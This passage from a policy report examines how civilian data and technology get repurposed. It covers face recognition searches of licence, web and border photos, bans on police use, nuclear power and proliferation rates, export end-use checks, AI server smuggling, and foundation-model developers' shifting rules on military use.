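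None of these percentages measures how often research is repurposed. A patent describes an invention that its owner may never build, so a citation doesn't show that anyone deployed the research. A conference paper has no approved purpose, so its use can't depart from one. Kalluri and colleagues also stress that they counted uses stated by the documents' own authors, so many of those uses were intended.

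A narrower count gives a very different picture. For the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, used language models to identify the tasks that papers address. They counted six tasks as surveillance:

- recognising faces;
- recognising the same person across cameras;
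- recognising actions;
- recognising emotions;
- counting crowds;
- detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system.

About 14,000 of roughly 260,000 computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5%, mentioned one of these tasks. The share stayed fairly stable over the five years. The 5.5% figure is a low estimate because the count excluded general techniques that surveillance systems also need, such as detecting objects or cleaning up blurry images. The count also included only papers in English.

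The 5.5% and the 79% can both be right. CSET leaves out a paper on detecting objects because it has no surveillance task, but a later patent for a security camera may cite that paper. Most computer-vision research does not name surveillance as its task, yet much of it is still useful for surveillance, so a regulator who judges a general technique by its topic could overlook that use.

### Driving-licence photos

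American states put photographs on driver's licences to show who may drive. Many later installed face recognition in their motor vehicle offices to catch people who applied for a second licence under another name. Police had always looked at licence photos at the roadside, but only to check a person they had already stopped, whereas a face search checks everyone in the database.

In August 2011 a new FBI unit began running such searches for the bureau's investigations. By December 2015 the unit could search, or ask others to search, the systems of 16 states, which held about 235 million photos. Most were licence photos, though a few states also included mugshots. With federal collections such as visa applications, the total came to 412 million. By 2019 the unit had agreements with 21 states and access to more than 641 million photos, according to GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2019).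 The photos cover fewer people than that, since many drivers have several on file.

The FBI needed no new law because it relied on written agreements with the states and on an exception for law enforcement in the federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994. As with Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code, a general power already covered a use that few people in the database would have expected. The Justice Department approved the privacy assessment for the unit only in May 2015, almost four years after searches began.

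The unit also recorded far more searches per photo after 2015. By the end of that year it had received about 142,000 probe photos and made or requested about 215,000 searches, or roughly 1.5 per photo. By April 2019 the totals had reached 153,636 photos and 390,186 searches, which works out to about 15 searches for each photo received after 2015. The unit probably began to send each photo to many more states, although it may also have changed how it counts searches.

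Of the 36,420 searches of state systems up to the end of 2015, only about 210 (0.6%) led the unit to send agents a likely candidate, compared with 4.4% of searches of visa photos. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the unit may have sent one person's picture to several states, and that person would normally have a licence in only one of them.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, gained access to Rhode Island's driver's licence photos through a 2008 contract with a biometrics company (GovExec, 2022). American Dragnet, a 2022 report from Georgetown's Center on Privacy and Technology, revealed the contract. It also found that ICE had requested face searches in at least 14 other states since 2015. The report estimated that ICE and officials searching on its behalf had scanned the photos of about one in three American adults.

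*Activists Worry About Potential Abuse of Face Scans for ICE* (Bajak, July 2019) reported that at least three states had scanned millions of licence photos for ICE without drivers' knowledge or consent. Outside police and federal agents had made nearly 2,000 searches in Utah alone, according to Taipei Times (2019). A researcher at the Georgetown centre called the scans "a huge bait and switch", because some of the states had issued licences to immigrants without legal status, partly so that they would drive legally.

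These records give an approximate base rate for the 50 states. The FBI had agreements with 16 states by 2015, and ICE had a contract or had made requests in 15. Four states are on both lists, so at least 27 of the 50 (54%) had allowed federal face searches of their licence photos or been asked to. The figure includes requests that a state may have refused. It would be higher if it also counted searches by each state's own police and agreements the FBI signed after 2015.

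### Web photos and Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017, built its database by copying pictures from Facebook, YouTube and many other websites, without asking any agency for photographs. It then computed a template for each face. A police officer uploads a probe photo and receives matching pictures with links to the pages where they appeared. People had posted the photos to share them, and several of the sites barred such copying in their terms.

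Police in Indiana were using Clearview's service by early 2019. When The New York Times described the company in January 2020, Clearview had more than three billion images, and more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service within the previous year. Large platforms demanded that Clearview stop copying their users' photos. The company replied that the photos were public and that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered its work.

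Clearview changed the purpose of the photos without the consent of the people who posted them or the websites that hosted them. The company is poor evidence of repurposing because it turned to police customers almost as soon as it had a product. Facebook's photo collection is a better case to count. Facebook opened in 2004, so its oldest photos were about 15 years old at the time of the first known police searches through Clearview, while new ones could have been only weeks old.

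Federal agencies also bought such services. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) found that six agencies made about 63,000 searches on four private or nonprofit services, including Clearview, between October 2019 and March 2022. This is an undercount because some services did not count searches. A seventh agency could not give a figure. Three of the seven had stopped using these services by April 2023.

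ICE told the auditors that only its criminal investigators used Clearview and that it had not used the service for immigration enforcement or deportations. In September 2025 it signed a new contract with the company, worth about $3.75 million. The stated uses were investigating child sexual exploitation and assaults on law enforcement officers, so ICE could now use Clearview to search for people who clashed with immigration agents.

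### Border photos on officers' phones

American border officers photograph most foreign visitors on arrival. The Traveler Verification Service, which dates from 2017, compares travellers' faces with passport and visa pictures. Its stated purpose is to confirm that people entering or leaving the country are who they claim to be.

By June 2025 ICE officers had a phone app called Mobile Fortify that sends a picture of someone's face to be compared with these border photos. It can return a name, date of birth, nationality and any deportation order. Officers can use it on a street far from any border. Internal documents that journalists obtained indicate that people cannot refuse the scan and that the government may keep the new photo for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen.

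The app reversed an earlier limit. According to American Dragnet, ICE policy had purportedly forbidden the agency's deportation branch from using face recognition for civil immigration enforcement since at least May 2020. ICE could drop that rule without asking Congress, and the branch's officers received the app about five years later.

Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026 over this and other practices. They said in their complaint that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. In June, Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reported that ICE wanted to give its tool to thousands of local police.

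Supporters can argue that a quick check helps officers confirm who someone is and release people stopped by mistake. This benefit depends on how accurate the match is and whether officers accept other evidence. In an Oregon case, an officer testified that the app had returned two different names for the same woman.

| Collection | Stated purpose | New use | Legal route | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
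| Driving-licence photos | Showing who may drive; later, catching duplicate applications | ICE access from 2008; FBI searches from 2011 | Exception in a 1994 statute; agreements and contracts | Differs by state; decades after the first photo licences |
| Web photos | Sharing, under each website's terms | Police searches through Clearview by early 2019 | No new law; police opened accounts | About 15 years for Facebook |
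| Border photos | Confirming travellers' identities | Checks by immigration officers inside the country by June 2025 | Internal approval; no new statute | About 8 years from the 2017 matching service |

A count of civilian systems turned coercive should include the licence and web photos but not the border photos, which, like the Danish DNA database, were used coercively from the start. Sania and colleagues found that administrative data had been taken over for law enforcement in both democracies and autocracies, but they chose their six systems partly because these were used for surveillance or policing, so their comparison can't show how often such takeovers happen.

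### Leads and wrongful arrests

Police value face recognition most when they have a picture but no name. The FBI credits it with helping to find a sex offender who had been a fugitive for nearly 20 years, a bank robber who was later convicted, and a man on its Ten Most Wanted list. Federal investigators also use it to identify children in abuse images. An FBI official told Congress at a 2019 hearing that such tools help agents investigate and catch terrorists and criminals, Biometric Update reported.

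The FBI treats a match as a lead, not as proof of identity. Specialists in its search unit review the results and send agents no more than two photos. This is a sensible safeguard because software that always returns 20 faces usually returns at least 19 wrong ones.

It is harder to say how well the tool works overall. A list of solved cases doesn't show how many the police would have solved anyway, or how often a search led them to pursue the wrong person. GAO recommended that the FBI check whether the state systems it relied on were accurate enough, but by 2019 the bureau had taken no action. GAO's later audit found that only 10 of the 196 FBI staff who used one private service had completed training in face recognition.

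Facial recognition errors have led to wrongful arrests. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams at his home for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurry frame from the shop's camera to his old driving-licence photo. Detroit paid him $300,000 in a 2024 settlement and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone. Kalluri and colleagues cite at least four wrongful arrests in the United States, all of Black men. By January 2025 The Washington Post had found at least eight, including that of a woman who was eight months pregnant.

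The count of eight is a minimum, because police do not always tell defendants that a face search led to them. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it, because American police forces publish no national total of arrests that began with a match. Accuracy also varies by product. Federal tests in 2019 found that many programs wrongly matched some demographic groups more often than others, but the testers detected no such difference in a few of the programs that search whole databases.

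### Bans, moratoria and settlements

San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition in May 2019, and over the next two years more than a dozen other American cities followed. After police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd in 2020, several technology companies also limited their sales. Some of the best-known restrictions have since lapsed or weakened:

| Restriction | Later history |
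|---|---|
| San Francisco: ban on police use, 2019 | Stayed on the books, but police asked other forces to run searches |
| California: ban on face recognition in police body cameras, 2020 | Expired in January 2023 |
| Vermont: statewide police moratorium, 2020 | Exception for child sexual exploitation cases, 2021 |
| New Orleans: ban on police use, 2020 | Loosened in 2022 for violent crimes |
| Virginia: near-ban for local police, 2021 | Replaced in 2022 by permission with conditions |
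| IBM: withdrawal from general-purpose face recognition, 2020 | Signed a British government contract that included it, 2023 |
| Amazon: one-year pause in police use, 2020 | Extended indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft: no sales to US police without a federal law, 2020 | Similar ban added to its OpenAI cloud service in 2024 |
| Clearview: settlement in Illinois, 2022 | Five-year ban on serving Illinois police runs until May 2027 |

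Five of these nine restrictions had expired or been weakened by the end of 2023, so at most four still held in full in 2026. These nine are well known and may not be typical of the rest. Calculating a survival rate for all the restrictions would require the current text of every city's ordinance, and there is no official register of them.

Limits on licence photos can be counted within a better-defined group. American Dragnet lists 14 states as having received ICE requests since 2015. By 2022, six of them (43%) had barred their motor vehicle offices from complying for civil immigration enforcement. That number may have changed, since the centre reissued the report with a new *Foreword, May 2025* (2025) but no updated findings. Vermont had also suspended the FBI's searches of its licence photos, Courthouse News reported from the 2019 hearing. States can evidently cut off access to photo databases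 they control, which websites cannot do for pictures that Clearview has already copied.

Court settlements depend heavily on one statute, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which lets residents sue companies that collect face templates without consent. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, used it to win the 2022 settlement, which also barred Clearview from selling its database to most private companies nationwide. In 2025 a judge approved a separate deal that gave the people in a class action a claim on 23% of Clearview, a stake then worth about $52 million. In September 2026, Rijo reports, a judge let a suit against Apple under the same law proceed and held that face data in Apple's cloud still counted as the company's even though it was encrypted. But the statute does not cover state and local agencies, so Illinois residents cannot use it against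 police who run the searches.

Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022 for collecting face photos, and the Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024 for the same practice. The company has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it, which makes the fines hard to enforce.

Local bans also have limited reach. The Washington Post found in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked other forces to run face searches at least five times since the city's ban. A later GAO survey of seven federal agencies found that all seven had used state or local face recognition systems as well as private services. A city's ban on its own police does not stop immigration officers from using Mobile Fortify there.

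## Diversion under inspection: civil nuclear power and export licences

Governments that sell reactors or sensitive goods abroad often insist on inspections, which few limits on police use of face recognition include. The recipient declares a civilian or otherwise acceptable use, the supplier approves the sale on that basis, and officials can later visit to check whether the goods are still being used as declared. Officials call it diversion when the recipient passes the goods to another user or uses them for another purpose.

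Civil nuclear power and export licences are the cases in this report that most resemble licensing a foundation model for a stated purpose. They also have better data, because governments keep lists of reactors and licences whether or not anything goes wrong.

### From a power station to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a civil power programme can bring a country closer to both. Reactors turn some of the uranium in their fuel into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel. Most power reactors also need enriched uranium. An enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7% to 3–5% for reactor fuel, and the same technology can raise it to the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer.

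Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, describes three ways analysts expected power programmes to spread nuclear weapons. A programme trains and equips physicists and engineers. It creates a nuclear establishment that may lobby for a bomb to gain money or prestige. It also gives a government a civilian reason to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology abroad. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 makes that reason easier to use because it guarantees its members the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

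### What safeguards inspect

In return, treaty members without nuclear weapons must place all their nuclear material under safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The operator of each plant reports how much material it holds, and inspectors check the reports with their own counts and measurements. For each period they work out a balance:

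- material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Checking for diversion is fairly simple at an ordinary power station. Fuel arrives and leaves in solid assemblies, which inspectors can count, unlike the copies of a downloaded AI model. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the assemblies between visits.

A reprocessing plant is much harder to check because it dissolves the fuel. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely more on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

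Safeguards can't stop a government from taking its own nuclear material, but they are supposed to reveal the diversion early enough for other countries to react. For decades they concentrated on sites that governments had declared. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. Miller judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept it.

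### Countries with power programmes

Miller lists 28 countries that had a power reactor running or under construction at some point up to 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. "Pursuit" here means taking an important step towards a weapon, such as making a cabinet decision or developing equipment with no other use. Sweden, Switzerland, Romania and Yugoslavia considered a bomb but took no such step.

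Seventeen countries pursued nuclear weapons in or after 1954, the year the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid. Seven had no nuclear power programme when they did so. Another five (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan) started work on weapons before they began building power reactors. The power programme came first in the remaining five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan).

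Even some of these five cases are doubtful. Only Argentina had a power reactor operating before it pursued weapons, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Iran had suspended construction of its Bushehr reactor when its weapons programme began during the war with Iraq.

The two lists give a rough base rate. Of the 33 countries that had a power programme before any pursuit of weapons, five (15%) later pursued them, and two (6%), India and Pakistan, had acquired them by 2017. The 28 countries that never pursued weapons include seven that inherited reactors when they became independent, such as Armenia and Slovakia, and four that never finished building one. Without those eleven, the share that pursued weapons rises to 5 of 22, or 23%.

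These shares ignore how long each country had a power programme. Miller therefore also counted country-years, each of which is one country observed for one year, between 1954 and 2000. The number of starts in this table follows from his percentages:

| Power programme | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
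| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with an operating reactor were slightly less likely than other countries to start a weapons programme. But countries with a reactor either operating or under construction were two and a half times as likely to start one. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten (p = 0.10). The wider definition is more useful to a regulator because a supplier has to approve a reactor before anyone builds it.

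The first comparison is based on one country and the second on four, so reclassifying a single case could change either result. Miller's list has five countries, but the second comparison includes only four, perhaps because he matched each year's reactors with the following year's weapons decisions. That would leave out a country that began both in the same year.

### Miller's regressions

Countries that build reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised, which also makes it easier for them to build a bomb. To allow for this, Miller used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event change with one factor while others stay fixed. He measured a country's power programme in three ways: whether it had a reactor operating or under construction, whether it had one operating, and how many it had operating. For each measure he ran one model that allowed only for time, one with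 industrial capacity and income per head, and one with political factors such as rivalries, alliances and openness to trade.

In seven of Miller's nine models, countries with nuclear power programmes had lower odds of pursuing weapons, but none of the nine effects differed from zero at the usual 95% confidence level. The strongest positive result came from the simplest model when it included reactors under construction (p = 0.09), and it weakened when Miller left out Iran (p = 0.26). After he controlled for industrial capacity and income, a power programme raised the estimated odds by 40%, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven.

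Miller deliberately did not control for membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or civil nuclear cooperation agreements. A power programme might lead to a bomb partly through these, so controlling for them could have hidden some of the programme's effect. Leaving them out made it easier for the data to support the view he was arguing against.

Miller's tests have low statistical power because so few countries have ever started a weapons programme, so they could easily miss a real effect. He acknowledges this, but argues that if scarce data were hiding a large effect, his estimates would be large, positive and imprecise, whereas most are small and negative. This is a good argument against the view that nuclear power programmes strongly promote weapons. It is less convincing against a moderate effect, because his data can't distinguish a 40% increase in the odds from no increase.

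He also compared how often countries that had started pursuing nuclear weapons acquired them. Four of the nine with a nuclear power programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. North Korea is hard to classify, because a consortium began building power reactors there in 2002 and stopped a year later. Counting it as a country with a power programme changes the results to five of ten and two of seven. Either way, there are too few countries for the comparison to show much.

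### Detection and sanctions

Miller argues that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. Foreign intelligence agencies can trace the programme's purchases and watch its sites, and the programme usually brings in inspectors. A government that wants to avoid attention may do better without one. Israel, for example, secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help, without a power programme.

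He tested this on 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8% of the assessments of countries with a power programme and in 51.5% of the others. They overestimated it in 48.1% and 15.2% respectively. That leaves 37% correct for countries with power programmes and 33% for those without, so a visible power programme seems to have made analysts more suspicious but not much more accurate. Officials choose which assessments to declassify, which may also distort the sample.

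Analysts who expected a country to seek nuclear weapons through its power programme could miss a country that took another route. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq could have a weapons capability by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier soon sold it a large reactor. By then Iraq was turning to enrichment, which doesn't require a reactor.

Sanctions are the other restraint. Among states pursuing weapons, those with a power programme were under US sanctions in 29% of country-years, compared with 8.9% for those without one. Sanctions can also do more damage to a country with reactors, because it may depend on imported fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran power reactors but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type. When Taiwanese officials discussed American demands over their nuclear work in 1977, most wanted to accept them because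 they expected nuclear plants to supply half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

Sweden began its nuclear programme partly to produce plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors depended on American heavy water, and using them to make a bomb would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish officials then found that reactors fuelled with enriched uranium made more financial sense, but the fuel would come from the United States and be subject to inspections. Miller concedes that Sweden and Taiwan are easy cases for his argument because both were friendly to Washington.

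Sanctions worked less well when the supplier had other priorities. The United States imposed them on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s and later waived them for geopolitical reasons. South Africa's leaders believed that giving up their weapons programme would not end sanctions, because the sanctions were also a response to apartheid. American influence over suppliers has also shrunk. American companies had sold only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017.

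Miller considered whether power programmes look safer than they are because suppliers refused to sell reactors to risky countries. He found attempts to stop Libya and Iran from building power reactors, but only the one against Libya succeeded, and both countries had already started weapons programmes. He can't rule out that countries choosing nuclear power are less interested in weapons for reasons missing from his data.

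A count of weapons programmes also leaves out countries that have come close to one. Twenty-one countries have built enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had power programmes. The plants may never have left civilian use, but they would shorten the time these countries would need to make a bomb.

### Why Fuhrmann found a higher risk

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He found that even help many people consider harmless, such as training scientists, raised the risk.

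Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted. Miller counted reactors built to generate electricity, while Fuhrmann counted agreements, which may cover a research reactor or a training course and may never lead to a power station. When Fuhrmann looked only at agreements related to nuclear power, they were also associated with a higher risk of pursuing nuclear weapons. But Miller names 24 countries that signed such agreements and never began building a power reactor in the years Fuhrmann's data cover.

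Five of those 24 (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) pursued nuclear weapons at some point. Miller counts them as countries without a power programme, so they raise the rate of weapons pursuit in his comparison group. Fuhrmann counts them as recipients of civil assistance, so they raise the rate among recipients if the agreement came before the pursuit. The same five countries can therefore make civil nuclear technology look safer in Miller's study and more dangerous in Fuhrmann's.

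Both findings may be correct, since they measure different things. A power station is large, easy to watch and dependent on imports, while a trained physicist can move to a weapons laboratory without causing a discrepancy in inspectors' records. Miller suggests that detection and sanctions restrain power programmes more than smaller forms of assistance. A government that already wants a bomb may also seek more agreements, in which case some of the assistance would be a result of its intentions rather than their cause.

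### India's 1974 test

India's first nuclear explosion used plutonium from a reactor that its suppliers had approved for peaceful purposes. Canada agreed in 1956 to provide the research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both peacefully, but the IAEA did not yet exist and the agreement did not provide for international inspections. CIRUS started up in 1960. India separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel at a plant near Mumbai and used it in a device exploded in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974.

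The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken its promise. Some engineers at the time hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and mines, and the agreement did not define "peaceful". Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would reconsider their cooperation if India set off a nuclear explosion, and it cut off nuclear supplies after the test. The vague wording let India argue that it was still within the approved purpose, as with cameras that a city buys "to improve public safety".

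| Entry | The CIRUS reactor |
|---|---|
| Approved purpose | Peaceful use, as India promised Canada and the United States |
| Who changed it | The recipient: India's government |
| Start date | July 1960 |
| First documented new use | The test of 18 May 1974, with plutonium from the reactor |
| Lag | Almost 14 years |
| Existing restriction | A written promise, without international inspection |

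CIRUS was a research reactor, so it does not count as a power programme under Miller's definition, although the Canadian deal is the kind of assistance that Fuhrmann studied. India is among Miller's five countries because it had also begun a power programme, which it used to justify building the plants that produced material for weapons.

Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common rules for nuclear exports. In 1978 the United States made its exports conditional on inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear sites, including those built without American help, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992. This closed the gap that CIRUS had exposed, but only for countries that still wanted to buy from these suppliers.

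### How officials check an export

Export licences apply the same idea to millions of smaller items. The buyer typically signs a statement naming the goods, their final user and their purpose, and promises not to pass the goods on without permission. In the United States, the State Department licenses defence goods, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses dual-use goods. Officials check everyone involved in a sale against their watch lists, then approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

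Officials can also carry out end-use checks. A pre-licence check tests whether the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits the buyer, looks for the goods and asks how they are being used. Commerce rates a check favourable if all is in order, unfavourable if there are signs of a violation, and unverified if the officer could not complete it. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a check on a freight company may show only that it passed the goods on properly, not where they ended up.

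Many failed checks do not involve civilian goods turned to military use. A dealer who passes a licensed rifle to an unlicensed buyer has diverted it, for example, but the rifle was already a weapon. The figures for defence goods are therefore evidence of how well recipients keep to a declared use, not of how often civilian technology is repurposed.

### Blue Lantern checks on defence goods

In fiscal year 2025, the State Department closed more than 350 cases under Blue Lantern, its programme of checks on defence goods, and 27% were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm that summarises the department's annual reports. The firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* gives the share for 2024 as 36% (123 of 341 cases), and its *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady* gives about 30% (67 of 226) for 2022.

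The summaries for the last two years give these leading reasons:

| Reason for an unfavourable result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Derogatory information or an unreliable foreign party | 27 | 29 |
| Order or receipt of the goods not confirmed | 10 | 20 |
| Existence of the foreign party not confirmed | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |
| Unlicensed party involved | 22 | Not listed |
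| Unauthorised re-export or transfer | 4 | Not listed |

The reasons for 2025 add up to 118, but 27% of 350 is only about 95, so some cases probably had more than one reason. Almost half of the reasons were refusals to cooperate. A company may refuse because it is hiding a diversion, but it may also dislike having foreign officials on its premises, or its government may forbid the visit. In 2024 only four cases, about 1% of all those closed, involved the plainest form of diversion, sending goods on without permission. Other such cases may be hidden among the refusals and missing goods.

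Officials also choose whom to check, so the failure rate among all buyers could be far lower. The department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag applications for possible checks. Some Blue Lantern checks also take place before anything ships, so a bad result can mean that officials stopped a risky sale in time.

The regional figures are even less stable. The unfavourable share in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% in 2024 to 50% in 2025. But the region accounted for only 2% of the checks that officials began in 2024, or about six, so the 16.7% could be one unfavourable result out of six.

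Arms that the American government transfers directly to other governments are monitored separately. GAO found that the State Department had reported three end-use violations to Congress since 2019, while officials had tracked more than 150 possible incidents. The department could not show that it had decided whether most of these incidents met the legal test for reporting. The number of reported violations would therefore be a poor guide to how often recipients broke the terms.

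### Commerce Department checks on dual-use goods

Dual-use exports bear more directly on the question of civilian technology in military hands. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, the bureau completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so there were about six checks for every 100 applications. This is not the share of licences checked, because many checks cover goods that needed no licence and one licence can cover many shipments.

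The report gives no failure rate. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, gives one for a narrower group of 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Officials rated 544 favourable (80%), 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). If every favourable rating was correct, between 6% and 20% of checked recipients broke the rules, depending on how many of the unverified ones did.

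These checks were targeted too. The United States imposed strict controls on exports to both countries in February 2022, and staff then looked for shipments that might reach them through other countries. But the staff had no common search method. One searched the previous 12 months of records and another searched five years, and most didn't say whether they used the bureau's targeting guidelines. So the sample is neither random nor a consistent selection of the riskiest cases.

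GAO's figures on firearms show how much the result of a check can depend on who does it. In 2020, responsibility for exports of most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns passed from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

| Checks | Number | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| State Department: firearms, fiscal 2017–2019 | 376 | 73% |
| Commerce: firearms, fiscal 2021–2023 | 310 | 92% |
| Commerce: goods linked to Russia or Belarus, fiscal 2022–2023 | 676 | 80% |

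Gun buyers are unlikely to have become so much more reliable in a few years. The State Department's figures also include automatic weapons, and the two departments checked different mixes of countries. GAO also found reasons to doubt some of the Commerce checks. The bureau had only 11 posts for export control officers abroad and sometimes used Commerce staff whose job was to promote American exports. These trade officers carried out 14 firearms checks. In 11, the officer also recruited foreign buyers for an American gun show, and in two the officer signed up the company as a delegate while checking it.

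A favourable check is also little guide to what happens later. In 2023 a gunman killed an Ecuadorian presidential candidate with an American firearm that had been exported to Peru under a Commerce Department licence.

### Checks in China

Inspectors need the host country's permission, and China withheld it for long periods. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023) reported a senior Commerce official's 2023 Senate testimony that China had not scheduled any checks for more than two years. The bureau then announced that if it couldn't complete a check, it might move the company to the Entity List, which makes American goods much harder to obtain. Officials completed more than 90 checks in the next seven months. As with reactor fuel, recipients cooperated when refusal threatened their supplies.

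Post-shipment checks still cover a tiny share of exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 checks for 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024. That is about one check for every 14,600 exports, though most exports are ordinary goods that carry little risk. The total shows some checks in years when China scheduled none, probably because it includes Hong Kong.

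Staff had left 99 of the 642 checks open in the bureau's computer system, and nobody had carried out 23 of those 99. Managers learned of this only from the auditors. Of the other 76, half had stayed open for more than a year. In 13 cases staff had not put companies with unsatisfactory results on the watch list, so later applications involving those companies might not get the extra scrutiny.

Follow-up was already weak in 2004, when GAO's audit *Export Controls* found that companies could still get licences after an unfavourable check. A 2025 amendment requires the bureau to report to Congress every year on end-use checks, according to Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025). If the bureau publishes the results, researchers could eventually calculate failure rates regularly.

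### Diverted AI servers

The goods most relevant to foundation models are the chips that train and run them. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. Each defendant faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

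A scheme like this would barely change the failure rate per check. The servers were worth about 1,400 times as much as all the goods covered by the 23 checks never carried out in China and Hong Kong. Even if a regulator found that nearly every recipient complied, one large buyer could have diverted most of the goods the regulator wanted to control.

The case is an alleged diversion but not evidence of military use, because the charges concern only where the servers went. A 2025 settlement comes closer to such evidence. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, agreed to a $95 million penalty for exports to restricted Chinese parties that the bureau describes as critical to modernising China's nuclear weapons.

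## Foundation models: from usage bans to military contracts

A company that offers a foundation model writes its own rules on permitted uses and can change them at any time without announcing it, whereas an exporter needs a government's permission to change the end use named on a licence.

A large customer can press a developer to change its public usage policy, but it can also negotiate separate terms, as American defence agencies did with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. By January 2026 the usage policy that applied to the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than the one for ordinary customers, a difference that readers of the public policy alone would have missed. The Pentagon's version allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*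 (2026).

A military can also use a model through another company's service. WIRED reported in March 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models while OpenAI still banned military use.

### Seven developers and their rules

| Developer | First public release | First rule on military use | Changes | First known military customer or use | Lag |
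|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Ban on "military and warfare", in force by 2023 | Ban removed in January 2024; rule against developing weapons kept | Cybersecurity work with DARPA, disclosed January 2024; drone defence with Anduril, December 2024 | 14 or 24 months |
| Google (US) | Bard, March 2023 | No weapons, and no surveillance that breaks international norms, June 2018 | Both limits removed in February 2025 | Pentagon contract, July 2025 | 28 months |
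| Meta (US) | Llama, February 2023 | Licence ban on military purposes | Exception for US defence agencies and contractors, November 2024; more allies added in 2025 | Scale AI's Defense Llama, November 2024 | 20 months |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude, March 2023 | Limits on weapons and surveillance, but no ban on military customers as such | Exceptions for selected government agencies from June 2024 | US defence and intelligence agencies, 2024 | 10 to 21 months |
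| xAI (US) | Grok, November 2023 | None known | None known | Pentagon contract, July 2025 | 20 months |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | None in the model's licence | None known | Partnership with Helsing, a German defence company, February 2025 | 16 months |
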